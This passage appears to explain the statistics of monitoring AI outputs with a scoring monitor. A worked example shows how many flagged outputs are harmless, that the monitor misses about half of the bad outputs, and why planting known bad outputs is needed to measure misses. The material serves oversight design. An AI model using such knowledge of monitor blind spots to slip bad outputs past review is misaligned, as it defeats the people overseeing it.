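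The score can also be one signal among several. Suppose a slower check examines the 10,045 flagged outputs from the earlier example, catches 90% of the bad ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive about 41 bad outputs and 100 harmless ones. The real result would probably be worse, since harmless text that is odd enough for the scorer to flag may also be flagged by the slower check.

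An output should not be considered safe just because its score is low. In the same example, the monitor fails to flag 54 of the 100 bad outputs. The chance that an output is bad is 1 in 10,000 before scoring and about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor doesn't flag it, so a low score is very weak evidence of safety. A random spot check of 1,000 unflagged outputs would include a bad one only about 5% of the time, so to measure what the monitor misses, the operator has to plant known bad outputs and count how many go unflagged.
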